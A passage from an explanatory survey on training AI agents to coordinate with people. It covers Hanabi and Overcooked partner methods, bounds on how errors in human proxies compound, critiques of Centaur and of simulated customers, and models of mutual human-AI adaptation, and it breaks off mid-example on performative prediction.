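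Further training can make a proxy stronger but less human, so the researchers checked whether the proxies still played like people. The proxies worked well with the original clones. In two-player games, they gave a hint on 45–48% of the turns when one was available, compared with 47% for people. They correctly predicted 63% of human moves in unseen two-player games and 44% in three-player games, slightly below the clones' 67% and 51%. Agents trained without the penalty did not coordinate well with either the clones or the proxies. The two-player proxies therefore seem fairly close to the people in the data, while the three-player proxies are less convincing.

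Entrants have to register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games, which they play over the internet because the researchers keep the proxies private. These were the average scores when the challenge opened:

| Agent | Human Hanabi data used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | All games | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| Best response to a clone | All games | 22.59 | 18.80 |
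| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Public games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Human-regularised self-play | Public games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
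| Clone | Public games | 2.12 | 3.31 |

With two players, off-belief learning, which uses no human games, scored 1.63 points higher than the best agent trained on the small public set of human games. It scored 1.55 points lower than the best response to a clone trained on the full data set, which is more than fifty times as large.

The three-player results leave out the off-belief agent because Dizdarević and colleagues had no version of it trained for three players. In those results, the best response to a clone trained on the public games did slightly worse than other-play, which used no data. The clone itself averaged only 3.31 points in the same test. With the full data set, the best-response method gained almost 7 points and finished well ahead of every agent limited to the public games.

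The full-data agent probably had an unfair advantage, however. It practised with a clone trained on the same games that the researchers used to build the proxies, so its training partner was similar to the partners it was tested with. The off-belief agent did not have this advantage. With real hanab.live players, the gap between the two agents could be smaller, or the off-belief agent could even be ahead. Dizdarević and colleagues call play with human participants the "ultimate validation" of their proxies and leave it to future work.

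Each team size also has only two proxies. Playing 1,000 games averages out the luck of the cards but not the differences between people. All the recorded players come from one community that shares a family of conventions, though the researchers argue that players mix these techniques in enough different ways to provide variety. But a beginner who has never heard of the H-group conventions would play differently. In the earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues, beginners averaged fewer than 15 points even with the better program.

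DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, played only 100 games. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average over 100 independent games could be off by up to 3.4 points at 95% confidence, so DeepSeek-R1's three-player lead of 0.59 points over human-regularised self-play does not show that it was better. The model is also old, so its scores are a poor guide to what later models could do.

Fictitious co-play did much worse in Hanabi than it had in *Overcooked*, even though the Hanabi version practised with 144 partners. This may be partly because mistakes do more damage in Hanabi. A player who misreads a hint may lose a life, and losing three lives reduces the score to zero, whereas a cook who guesses wrongly loses only a few steps and can then see what the other cook is doing. Hanabi also allows far more private codes than *Overcooked* does, so people's conventions are less likely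 to resemble any that emerged in the 36 training runs.

### More partners, or better-chosen ones

Adding partners to the pool doesn't always help. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a guessing game to illustrate this. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains a point for a correct guess, loses one for a wrong guess, and gets nothing if he passes. They play 16 rounds, and Bob learns the true number after each one.

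If Alice gives each number its own signal, she has 24 possible codes. A Bob who sticks to one code will be right a quarter of the time on average over all 24, for a total of −8. A Bob who passes on unfamiliar signals and remembers what each one meant passes only about three times and scores about 13. The second strategy is hard to learn, though. Ni and colleagues found that as the pool of Alices grew, a single best response to all of them adapted poorly and settled on one fixed way of playing. They did better by sorting the partners into groups that work well together, training a specialist for each group, and having the agent infer which group a new partner belongs to.

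Other researchers have tried to choose the partners more carefully. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, make practice partners avoid particular situations. In its simplest form, their method changes a partner's reward r to

r − α if the next state is on the blocked list, and r otherwise.

A cook who loses points for standing in one corner has to find another way to make soup, and each new list of blocked states produces a different cook. The method gradually stops blocking states the task requires, because the agent learns little from a partner who can never pick up a plate.

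Kang and colleagues tested this in a game where four agents must go to four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Fictitious co-play agents scored 987 with their own copies but 236 with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with blocked partners scored 982 with their own copies and 957 with agents from other runs. Those other runs used the same method, so the result shows success at zero-shot coordination in the strict sense. Kang and colleagues also report good results with human partners.

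*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to invent the training partners. The model describes different ways to play, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and then writes a short program for each. A second model checks whether the program's play fits the description. In *Overcooked*, agents trained with only one or two of these partners always scored about zero with at least one test partner. Agents trained with three or more had much higher worst scores.

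The same study points to a weakness of fictitious co-play. In its version of *Overcooked*, most of the self-play partners had learned to fetch onions, so agents trained with them never learned to do it and failed with partners who left that job to the agents. Thirty-two training runs can therefore provide much less variety than one would expect. The test partners were all hand-written programs, and Teiletche and colleagues say a human study is still necessary.

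Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, build human physical limits into the practice partners. Their agents land a spacecraft in pairs, with one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The practice partners react after a delay of 140–190 milliseconds, need a pause before their next action, and don't notice small changes in speed or angle. These limits come from published research on human reaction times and perception.

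They compared the partners with 20 people who played the game alone. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, the limited partners 1.62 times and ordinary agents 6.12 times. Across 22 such measures, the limited partners were closer to people overall, but not on every measure. For example, people and ordinary agents both touched neither control 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the limited partners.

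Training with more human-like partners has not yet produced a better teammate. The agent trained with limited partners did about as well as one trained by fictitious co-play when each was paired with new artificial partners. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people, which will also test whether rankings based on artificial partners remain accurate with human partners.

### People as the target but not the training material

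A designer can use human data to train an agent or to test it. The data-free methods use it only for testing. Fictitious co-play is considered a success in *Overcooked* because 114 people scored well with it, and off-belief learning outperforms fictitious co-play in Hanabi when measured with proxies built from over 100,000 human games. In the earlier notation, success still means a high J(π, D), where D describes people, but the designer trains the agent on some other distribution and hopes that the result carries over to D.

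These methods therefore weaken the case for recording people before training, but not the case for naming a population. Choosing artificial partners without human data means guessing what people are like, and each method rests on a different guess:

| Method | What has to be true of people | People who would cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | They act like fully or partly trained programs | A group with a habit that no training run found |
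| Cross-environment cooperation | Their habits follow from the task | Drivers who keep right because everyone else does |
| Off-belief learning | Their signals grow out of literal meanings | Card players with an agreed secret code |
| Other-play | They don't rely on labels to coordinate | The 36 of Schelling's 42 respondents who chose heads |
| State blocking | They differ in the situations they avoid | Cooks who go everywhere, but at unexpected times |
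| Partners written by a language model | They play roles that the model can imagine | Players whose habits nobody has described in writing |
| Partners with human physical limits | Their reflexes and perception shape how they play | Two people with equal reflexes and opposite plans |

The last two methods do use data about people, though not records of people doing the task. The language model's information about cooks came from human writing, and the reaction times from laboratory experiments.

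Some of these guesses seem to be good. The off-belief agent had never seen the H-group conventions, yet it averaged 21 points with proxies that follow them, which suggests that those conventions draw heavily on the literal meaning of hints. But practice with artificial partners can't reveal which option people will choose when the choice is purely arbitrary. Most of Schelling's respondents chose "heads" in a single round of heads or tails, but an agent trained with a pool of self-play agents has no reason to prefer it unless the pool happens to.

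Shah also described a hybrid, in which the designer trains a system broadly and then adjusts it to a particular task. Jha and colleagues did this with kitchens by giving their agent extra practice in the one where they would test it. Its scores with other agents improved there but fell in unfamiliar kitchens. A designer could do the same with people by starting with an agent that already copes with many artificial partners and adjusting it to a small set of human records. In Hanabi, the designer would adjust the off-belief agent to the 1,858 public games, a combination missing from the opening leaderboard. The designer would then need the records only for what broad practice can't teach, such as which side of the road people use. Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated cars needed just 20 recorded actions to learn that.

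## When the model of people is wrong

No set of records covers everything people might do, and a human proxy's predictions outside the recorded situations are only guesses. The harm from a wrong guess depends on whether the designer uses the proxy as a training partner or a test partner.

Errors in a training partner change what the agent learns. Carroll and colleagues' cloned cooks, for example, took a random action whenever they had stood still for three steps. An agent that practises with such a clone could learn to keep pushing forward in a narrow passage, because the clone soon moves out of the way. A person might instead wait for the agent to move.

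Errors in a test partner don't affect the agent, but they mislead the designer, who may choose the worse of two agents or release one that isn't ready. A good test can catch the effects of a bad training partner, but not if the training and test partners share the same errors, as they may have in the Hanabi challenge.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a game lasts T steps and each step earns between 0 and 1 point. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If people turn left half the time and the proxy turns left 51% of the time, the distance is 0.01. Assume this distance between the proxy's next action and a person's is at most e after every possible history of play.

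Now imagine that the agent plays two games at once, one with the proxy and one with a person. As long as the two games are identical, we can match up the partners' random choices so that they differ with probability at most e at each step. The chance that the games have parted by step t is therefore at most te. Before they part, they earn the same points, and afterwards they can differ by at most 1 point per step. So for any agent strategy π,

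|J(π, proxy) − J(π, people)| ≤ e + 2e + … + Te = eT(T+1)/2.

The error grows with the square of the game's length because a longer game has more steps at which the partners can differ, and each difference can affect more later steps.

Training with the proxy can cost twice as much. Let π* be the best strategy with people and π̂ the best with the proxy. Moving π* from people to the proxy lowers its score by at most eT(T+1)/2. With the proxy, π̂ scores at least as much as π*. Moving π̂ from the proxy to people lowers its score by at most another eT(T+1)/2. Adding these up gives

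J(π*, people) − J(π̂, people) ≤ eT(T+1).

| Steps (and highest possible score) | Error e | Most that an agent's score can shift | Most that training with the proxy can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 18.3 | 36.6 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 1.83 | 3.66 |
| 400 | 0.001 | 80.2 | 160.4 |

With an error of one percentage point in a 60-step game, the agent that is best for the proxy may lose 36.6 of a possible 60 points with people. The bound guarantees that two agents will rank in the same order with people as with the proxy only if their proxy scores differ by more than 36.6 points.

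This is a worst case, and how close a real task comes to it depends on whether players can recover from mistakes. Suppose a team earns a point per step for 60 steps, unless one partner leaves permanently. With a proxy that never leaves, the agent scores 60. With people who leave with probability 1% at each step, it averages 44.8, which is 15.2 points lower. But if those people return after missing a single step, the agent averages 59.4. Hanabi, where three wrong plays end the game, is closer than Overcooked to the case where the partner never returns.

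The effect of the proxy's error also depends on how much people agree with each other. If 60% of people say "heads" and the proxy says it 49% of the time, the error is 0.11. The agent will learn to say "tails" and score 0.40 instead of 0.60, which is nearly the largest loss the bound allows. In Schelling's survey, 86% of respondents chose heads, so the proxy would have to underestimate that share by 36 percentage points before the agent learned the wrong word.

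### Why accurate predictions are not enough

The bound assumes a small error after every possible history, but designers usually measure a proxy's average error on recorded games between people. A proxy can have a low average error and still violate the assumption.

In the population where 70% of people always play convention A and 30% always play B, a clone that ignores past moves will choose A with probability 0.7 in every round, which exactly matches the records for each round taken alone. Over ten rounds with this clone, an agent that always plays A averages 7 points, and one that opens with A and then copies its partner's last move averages 5.92. With the people themselves, always playing A still averages 7 points, but copying averages 9.7. Testing with the clone therefore ranks the two agents in the wrong order, because the clone doesn't reflect that each person sticks to one convention.

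Rare situations are another problem. If a situation accounts for one in a thousand recorded steps, a proxy can be completely wrong about it and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. An agent that learns to bring about that situation in every game will depend on the error each time. It may also bring about situations that never occur in the records, since the recorded players were playing with other people.

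Training makes such situations more likely, because it favours whatever scores well with the proxy. Suppose an agent is choosing among 100 plans, each worth exactly 10 points with people, and the proxy's score for each plan is off by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the top-scoring plan will score about 15 points, but the agent will get only 10 from choosing it. If there were one more plan, worth 12 points, that the proxy scored correctly, the agent would almost always pass it over.

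The proxy in this example is right on average about every plan, and the disappointment comes entirely from picking the plan with the highest estimate. Reinforcement learning searches through far more than 100 plans, which may partly explain why Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agent did so much worse with people than with its clone.

### Checking artificial cooks against real ones

A designer can check a proxy for people by testing the same agents with both the proxy and real people. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with 145 people in two *Overcooked* kitchens. Each person played a one-minute round with each of seven agents in both kitchens, in random order, with the agents identified only by colour. The researchers compared the ranking of five training methods from these human tests with the rankings from tests with three kinds of artificial partner.

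The artificial partners were clones of human players, agents trained by self-play, and a set that the researchers designed. For this last set, they added rewards or penalties for events such as picking up a dish or delivering a soup, so that one cook might avoid the pot and another might never serve. They trained up to 194 of these cooks and kept up to 30 that called for very different responses from a teammate. They also divided an agent's score with each cook by the score of an approximate best response to that cook, so that an incompetent partner didn't count against the agent.

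The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the one from people. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. People and all three kinds of partner put the self-play method last, which raises the correlations. The last two columns therefore give the correlations for the other four methods only.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring, five methods | Counter Circuit, five methods | Coordination Ring, four methods | Counter Circuit, four methods |
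|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by the researchers | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Clones of people | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

In Counter Circuit, a designer who relied on the clones would have chosen the method that came third with people. The specially designed cooks did better, although two kitchens and five methods are not much evidence. A random ordering of five methods would reach a correlation of 0.60 or more about 18% of the time and 0.90 or more about 4%.

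Another study gives less reason for confidence. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tested four of the same methods with 36 students and with artificial partners. According to the 2025 preprint of *Who is Helping Whom?*, the artificial partners were the ones generated by *ZSC-Eval*. These were the average scores in Counter Circuit:

| Training method | How it chooses practice partners | With artificial partners | With people |
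|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | They have extra preferences, such as avoiding a task | 160 | 41.1 |
| Maximum-entropy training | They get a bonus for behaving differently from each other | 140 | 50.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | They come from separate training runs and different skill levels | 100 | 22.6 |
| Cooperative open-ended learning | It keeps adding partners to overcome pairings that work badly | 100 | 76.2 |

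The method that tied for last when paired with artificial partners did best when paired with people. Biswas and colleagues don't make this comparison themselves, and the two sets of games may have differed in other ways. Some numbers in their text also don't match their tables, so the scores should be read cautiously.

People also ranked the methods differently in the two studies. Cooperative open-ended learning came first of the four with Biswas and colleagues' students in Arizona, but last of the four with Wang and colleagues' participants in Shanghai. The participants differed, and the agents may have too. One trial with people isn't enough to establish which training method is best.

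### Centaur and its critics

A language model could stand in for people in many more tasks than a cloned cook can. Binz, Akata and colleagues published a prominent attempt, Centaur, in *Nature* in 2025. They trained an existing language model further on psychology experiments. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, puts Centaur's training data at over 10 million trials from about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks, and acknowledges that Centaur outperformed the best specialised models of those tasks.

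However, predicting people is a different task from standing in for them. A model predicting someone's tenth choice can use the nine choices that person really made, but a model standing in for a person has to continue from its own earlier choices. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes how Centaur does this. The model receives the instructions and makes a choice, then receives the instructions together with that choice and makes the next one, and so on. Every later choice therefore depends on a history that includes any early departure from human behaviour.

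*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that this difference matters in practice. Centaur predicted people's choices accurately, but the behaviour it generated diverged systematically from human data. One of the tests was a reversal learning task, in which people must change their choices when the rewards change. Centaur had trained on tasks of the same general type, so unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain the failure.

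Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain how people think. Pirolli calls it a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that a test of outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. A designer who needs a practice partner can accept this, because a partner that behaves like a person is useful however it works inside. But if a model reaches human-like answers through a different process than people do, we have less reason to expect such answers in new situations, which a trained agent will create.

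Supporters of such models also want them checked. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that Centaur's data are often hard to distinguish from human data, and raises the possibility of simulating a particular kind of participant, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. But it also says that researchers must keep calibrating any simulator against human data that it wasn't trained on.

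### Customers who are too polite

Developers already test customer-service agents with language models that play the customer. In a public test called τ-bench, an agent changes flights or handles returns for a simulated customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. Two studies replaced the simulated customers with people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The same agent, GPT-5.2, served every customer and succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once, while a person might just say they need help with a return. The simulated customers were also more polite. GPT-4o, for example,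 used polite language in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

The researchers combined measures of behaviour, task success and customer ratings into a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

A simulated customer can make the task harder without being more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which models trained on real users' messages substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance, and attributes the drop to the models' greater realism. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or behave like people, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. But these models had low similarity scores, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service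 agent. Zhou and colleagues think the agent did worse because the models couldn't follow the instructions they were given.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They grouped retail tasks by how many times an agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, and chose three tasks for each count from zero to five. The simulated success rate across these 18 tasks therefore averaged 50%, compared with 45.2% for US participants. The gap between these averages understates the simulator's error, which was 15.1 percentage points on a typical task, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants.

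Some of that gap comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so even a perfect simulator would have looked too pessimistic about the "0%" tasks. Comparisons between groups of people are safer, because all the groups drew their tasks from the same 18. These comparisons show that a proxy can be least accurate for the people the agent serves worst. The simulator's error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English, with whom the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom it succeeded 39.4% of the time.

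Conversations with simulated customers and with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. Human customers more often caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding the task or only partly following it. A designer who studied only simulated failures might spend time correcting the agent's execution when real customers needed it to clear up misunderstandings.

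Neither study shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each compared people and simulators using a single agent. (Zhou and colleagues repeated their work with a second agent, but to check whether the simulators' ranking held up, which it largely did.) A simulator that raised every agent's success rate by the same amount would still rank them correctly. But suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time when customers give every detail at once and 50% when they don't, while agent B succeeds 70% and 65% of the time. If 90% of simulated customers give every detail at once, A leads by 77% to 69.5%. If only 40% of people do so, B is better, by 67% to 62%.

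### Who did the cooking

A task score can mislead even when real people test the agent. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. They thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Customers can't see the database, so some of these disagreements may be their mistakes, but the score clearly doesn't measure what they think of the service.

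A team can score well in *Overcooked* even if the person does all the work and the agent only keeps out of the way. Biswas and colleagues therefore measure interdependence, which occurs when one player's action makes a later action by the other player possible. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, that counts as one instance. They call the interdependence constructive if the onion ends up in a soup and the cooks haven't just passed it back and forth.

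In Counter Circuit, where each cook can make soup alone, teams of a person and an agent averaged only 0.9 to 1.9 constructive handovers per game, and handovers correlated weakly with score (0.19). People often offered the agents something, but the agents ignored 70% to 98% of these offers. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks need each other, teams averaged 7 to 12 constructive handovers, and the correlation with score was 0.81.

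That higher correlation is partly due to the kitchen's layout. In Forced Coordination, the onions and plates are on one side of the counter and the pots are on the other, so each soup requires handing over three onions and a plate. A soup is worth 20 points, or 5 points per handover, and all four methods averaged almost exactly 5 points per handover with people. Counting handovers there adds little information beyond the score. The measure is more useful in kitchens where cooperation is optional.

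Biswas and colleagues paired each agent in Counter Circuit with a scripted cook that only put onions on the counter. The agents trained by hidden-utility self-play and fictitious co-play used none of the onions and scored zero, although the hidden-utility agent had scored 160 with the artificial partners in the same kitchen. Both agents' earlier scores had depended on partners that did more of the work or needed less help.

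An agent can be a good partner even if it makes few handovers. If a team cooks fastest when its members work separately, an agent that accepts every onion will slow the team down. Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive handovers during training, and the agents made more of them without losing points, but the researchers didn't report testing those agents with people. A designer who cares about soups should keep the soup count as the target and count handovers only to learn how the team made the soups.

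### Measuring the error and reducing it

A designer can measure a proxy's error by letting people play with the agent. This matters because a proxy may seem only to replace ignorance of how partners behave with ignorance of how far they differ from the proxy. When we average over every possible partner, no amount of data can reduce our ignorance. Zhou and colleagues tested their agent with people and found that the simulator with the highest estimate overstated the agent's success by 14 percentage points.

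Such a test can be small and still improve on the theoretical guarantee. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average over 20 randomly chosen people is within about 0.30 of the true value with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. In the 60-step game, that margin is about 18 points, the same as the worst-case shift for a proxy with an error of one percentage point. With 200 people, it falls to under 6 points. But people can't play the millions of practice games that training takes, so a designer still has reason to train with proxies and test with people.

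Training with several proxies reduces the errors they don't share. In the example with 100 plans, averaging four proxies with independent errors would cut the best plan's apparent advantage from 5 points to 2.5. The designer can also be wary of plans on which the proxies disagree. If four proxies give estimates of 9, 11, 19 and 21 points for one plan, and all give 11 for another, an agent that compares plans by their lowest estimates will choose the second. But proxies trained on the same records will share many errors. Most of Zhou and colleagues' general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than people did, so averaging them would not have removed the bias.

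A penalty for departing from human play, like the one in the driving and Hanabi experiments, also limits the damage. But it may make the agent avoid a good strategy just because few people have tried it, and its advantage with real Hanabi players is still unproven.

Repeated trials with people address the missing situations. The designer trains an agent, records people playing with it, adds those games to the records, and trains a new proxy and a new agent. The new records cover the situations that the agent creates. This costs more than the other remedies because every cycle needs more people, and the designer has to keep some of them for testing only. Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to test, in which simulators compare agents on every task and people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each domain.

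Correcting a proxy by hand is less dependable. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to make it act more like their participants, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success when they told simulated customers to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups with the largest errors.

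The objection still holds for guarantees that cover every agent. A trial measures the proxy's error only with the agents that took part, and a new agent may lead people into situations that none of the earlier agents created. Designers therefore have to repeat the trial if they change the agent substantially or if people's behaviour may have changed since the last one.

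## When people change in response to the AI

People may not go on behaving as they did before they met the agent. The *Overcooked* players, for example, learned to work around the habits of self-play agents. The partner distribution then depends on which agent the designer deploys, and the score to maximise becomes

J(π, D(π)),

where D(π) describes how people play once they are used to agent π. A designer can sample people before building the agent, but D(π) doesn't exist until someone deploys π.

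### When both partners give way

An agent that copies its partner's last move will never match a person who also copies, if the two start on different sides.

When a person and an AI disagree, one has to hold firm while the other switches, and which one should hold firm depends on the person. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) considers a person and a robot turning a table together, clockwise or counter-clockwise. It defines the person's adaptability, α, as the probability that they switch to the robot's direction after a disagreement. If the robot holds firm, the two agree on the next step with probability α, so a disagreement lasts 1/α steps on average. If the robot instead switches to the direction the person just chose, they agree with probability 1 − α.

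| Adaptability α | Average length of a disagreement if the robot holds firm | If the robot copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 1.1 steps |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.9 | 1.1 steps | 10 steps |
| 1 | 1 step | It never ends |

The robot has to estimate α from the person's reactions. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) tested a robot arm that does this. In the study, 51 people steered the arm with a joystick to clear two bottles off a table. Each person said which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made that choice worth 10 points to the robot and the other bottle worth 11.

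One version of the robot always went for the better bottle, and another always followed the person. A third estimated the person's goal and adaptability, and aimed for the better bottle only if the person seemed likely to switch to it. This robot lost 0.32 points for each step of clear disagreement, so about three such steps cancelled out the better bottle's extra point. It therefore gave way to stubborn people.

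With the third robot, 9 of 16 people steered towards the better bottle in the last of three trials, and 12 did so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot always followed them ever changed bottles. People trusted the third robot more than the one that ignored them (p = 0.010), and about as much as the one that always followed them. But the groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar results when people and robots handled objects together or had to move around each other.

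### Partners who punish mistakes, and partners who forgive them

An agent can learn a person's adaptability only if its early mistakes do no lasting harm. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, begin with a game in which one mistake is permanent. Alice chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and the table gives Alice's payoff in each round:

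| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays a1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays a2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two "grim trigger" strategies, and Alice doesn't know which. One plays b1 as long as Alice plays a1, and the other plays b2 as long as she plays a2. After her first wrong move, Bob plays b3 forever. If Alice opens with a1, she earns 2 per round with one kind of Bob but only 1 with the other. Her best option is to choose between a1 and a2 by coin toss and stick with the result, which earns 1.5 per round on average with each kind. She can't raise that average to 2 by learning which Bob she has, because she finds out only by making the wrong move.

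Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such strategies may seem unrealistic between cooperating partners, but they think an agent might well retreat to a safe option when its partner does something unexpected. The high-caste men in Uttar Pradesh behaved somewhat like this, often giving up after attempting a joint project alone.

More surprisingly, forgiveness doesn't solve the problem. Loftin and Oliehoek call Bob open-ended if Alice's past moves never affect what she can earn in the long run by committing to one action. It might seem that she could then try every action and keep the best. But in a game where Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions and score 1 if they match, Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for every learning method there is an open-ended Bob with whom Alice's long-run average falls short of the best single action by at least

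½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where N is at least 3 and δ can be as small as we like. The shortfall is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof constructs a Bob for each type of learner. If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly done so, then matches only the action she was least likely to settle on. With ten actions, she loses about 0.8 per round. If she never stops switching, Bob plays at random for longer than she is likely to stay with her current action. He would have matched her if she had kept playing it, so she loses about 0.9 per round. A learner that sometimes settles and sometimes keeps switching can reduce these losses, but not below the bound.

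This Bob has powers that no person has. He knows Alice's learning method, remembers everything, and can make her wait for any length of time in a game that never ends. Against some learners, he may need a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

In a milder and seemingly more realistic version of the problem, Bob responds to how often Alice has chosen each action in the past. If she has played a1 a thousand times, she must play a2 more than a thousand times before he follows her. A designer who watched only the first fifty rounds of a2 would wrongly conclude that he never adapts. People with long-standing habits could look equally inflexible in a short trial.

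Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts rationally, given what he believes about Alice. For example, if he is sure she will always play a1, a grim trigger is needlessly complicated, because always playing b1 earns just as much. They leave it to future work to find a learning method with guarantees under this assumption.

### Imitating people briefly, then committing

Restricting the population helps more when the designer also has records of it. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies populations whose members are consistent and compatible. Members are consistent if, with any partner, they earn nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against that partner's moves. They are compatible if any two of them together do nearly as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves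 on for both players.

Consistency and compatibility each rule out a failure that the other allows. If matching on A scores 2 and matching on B scores 1, two consistent players can still settle on B. Compatible players who aren't consistent may punish an outsider's first mistake forever.

Even with both properties, an outsider can't reliably join in without data. Members might open with a secret handshake, a sequence of k moves that tells the partner their type, meaning what they want from the game. With N actions, two players can produce N^(2k) different openings. If these are equally common and M of them are in the records, an outsider fails the handshake with probability

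(1 − 1/N^k) · (1 − M/N^(2k)),

the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the chance of meeting an opening that isn't in the records. With ten actions and three moves there are a million openings, and the records must contain about 900,000 of them to keep the failure rate to 10%. The number of records needed therefore grows in proportion to N^(2k). (The theorem's statement gives this order, but its proof ends with N^(3k), which the handshake argument doesn't support.)

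An outsider who had to imitate a member for the whole game would need far more records still. Loftin and colleagues show that a shorter imitation is enough:

1. Learn from the records how members open, and imitate them for the first few rounds.
2. Count how often each combination of actions occurred in those rounds.
3. Use these frequencies to choose a strategy, and keep to it for the rest of the game.

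The last step relies on the partner's consistency. A consistent partner will find a good reply to a fixed strategy, and the agent chooses a strategy whose best reply is worth at least as much to the partner, on average, as the opening rounds were.

Loftin and colleagues measure success by the partner's payoff rather than the agent's. They prove a limit on how far the partner's average payoff can fall below what a good equilibrium would give. Part of the limit depends on how consistent and compatible the population is. The rest comes from having too little data. For K recorded games, |Θ| types and t imitated rounds, it is

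N^(2(t+1)) · |Θ| · t² · ln K / K.

With two actions, two types, three imitated rounds and a million games, this is 256 × 2 × 9 × 13.8 / 1,000,000, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Imitating ten rounds would take roughly 350 billion games to reach the same figure. Both numbers come from an upper bound, so the number of games actually needed may be much lower. The saving from imitating fewer rounds also depends on members reaching a good outcome within three rounds.

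People don't always satisfy the consistency assumption, at least when we measure payoffs in money. A student who keeps refusing 20% offers in the ultimatum game falls further behind what they would have earned by accepting. The assumption may still hold if the payoff includes how much the student values fairness, but the designer then has to find out how much that is.

### Old data can recommend the wrong convention

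Even when everyone adapts smoothly, the designer can fit an agent to behaviour that the agent will then change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcome.

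"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two goals that coincide when people don't change. Applied to an agent and its partners, an agent is performatively stable if it is a best response to the behaviour it produces in them. It is performatively optimal if no other agent would score higher when each is scored after people have adapted to it.

Suppose both players in a game score 1 if they match on A and 1.2 if they match on B. Before the AI is deployed, 70% of people choose A. That share rises to 90% if the AI always plays A and falls to 10% if it always plays B.

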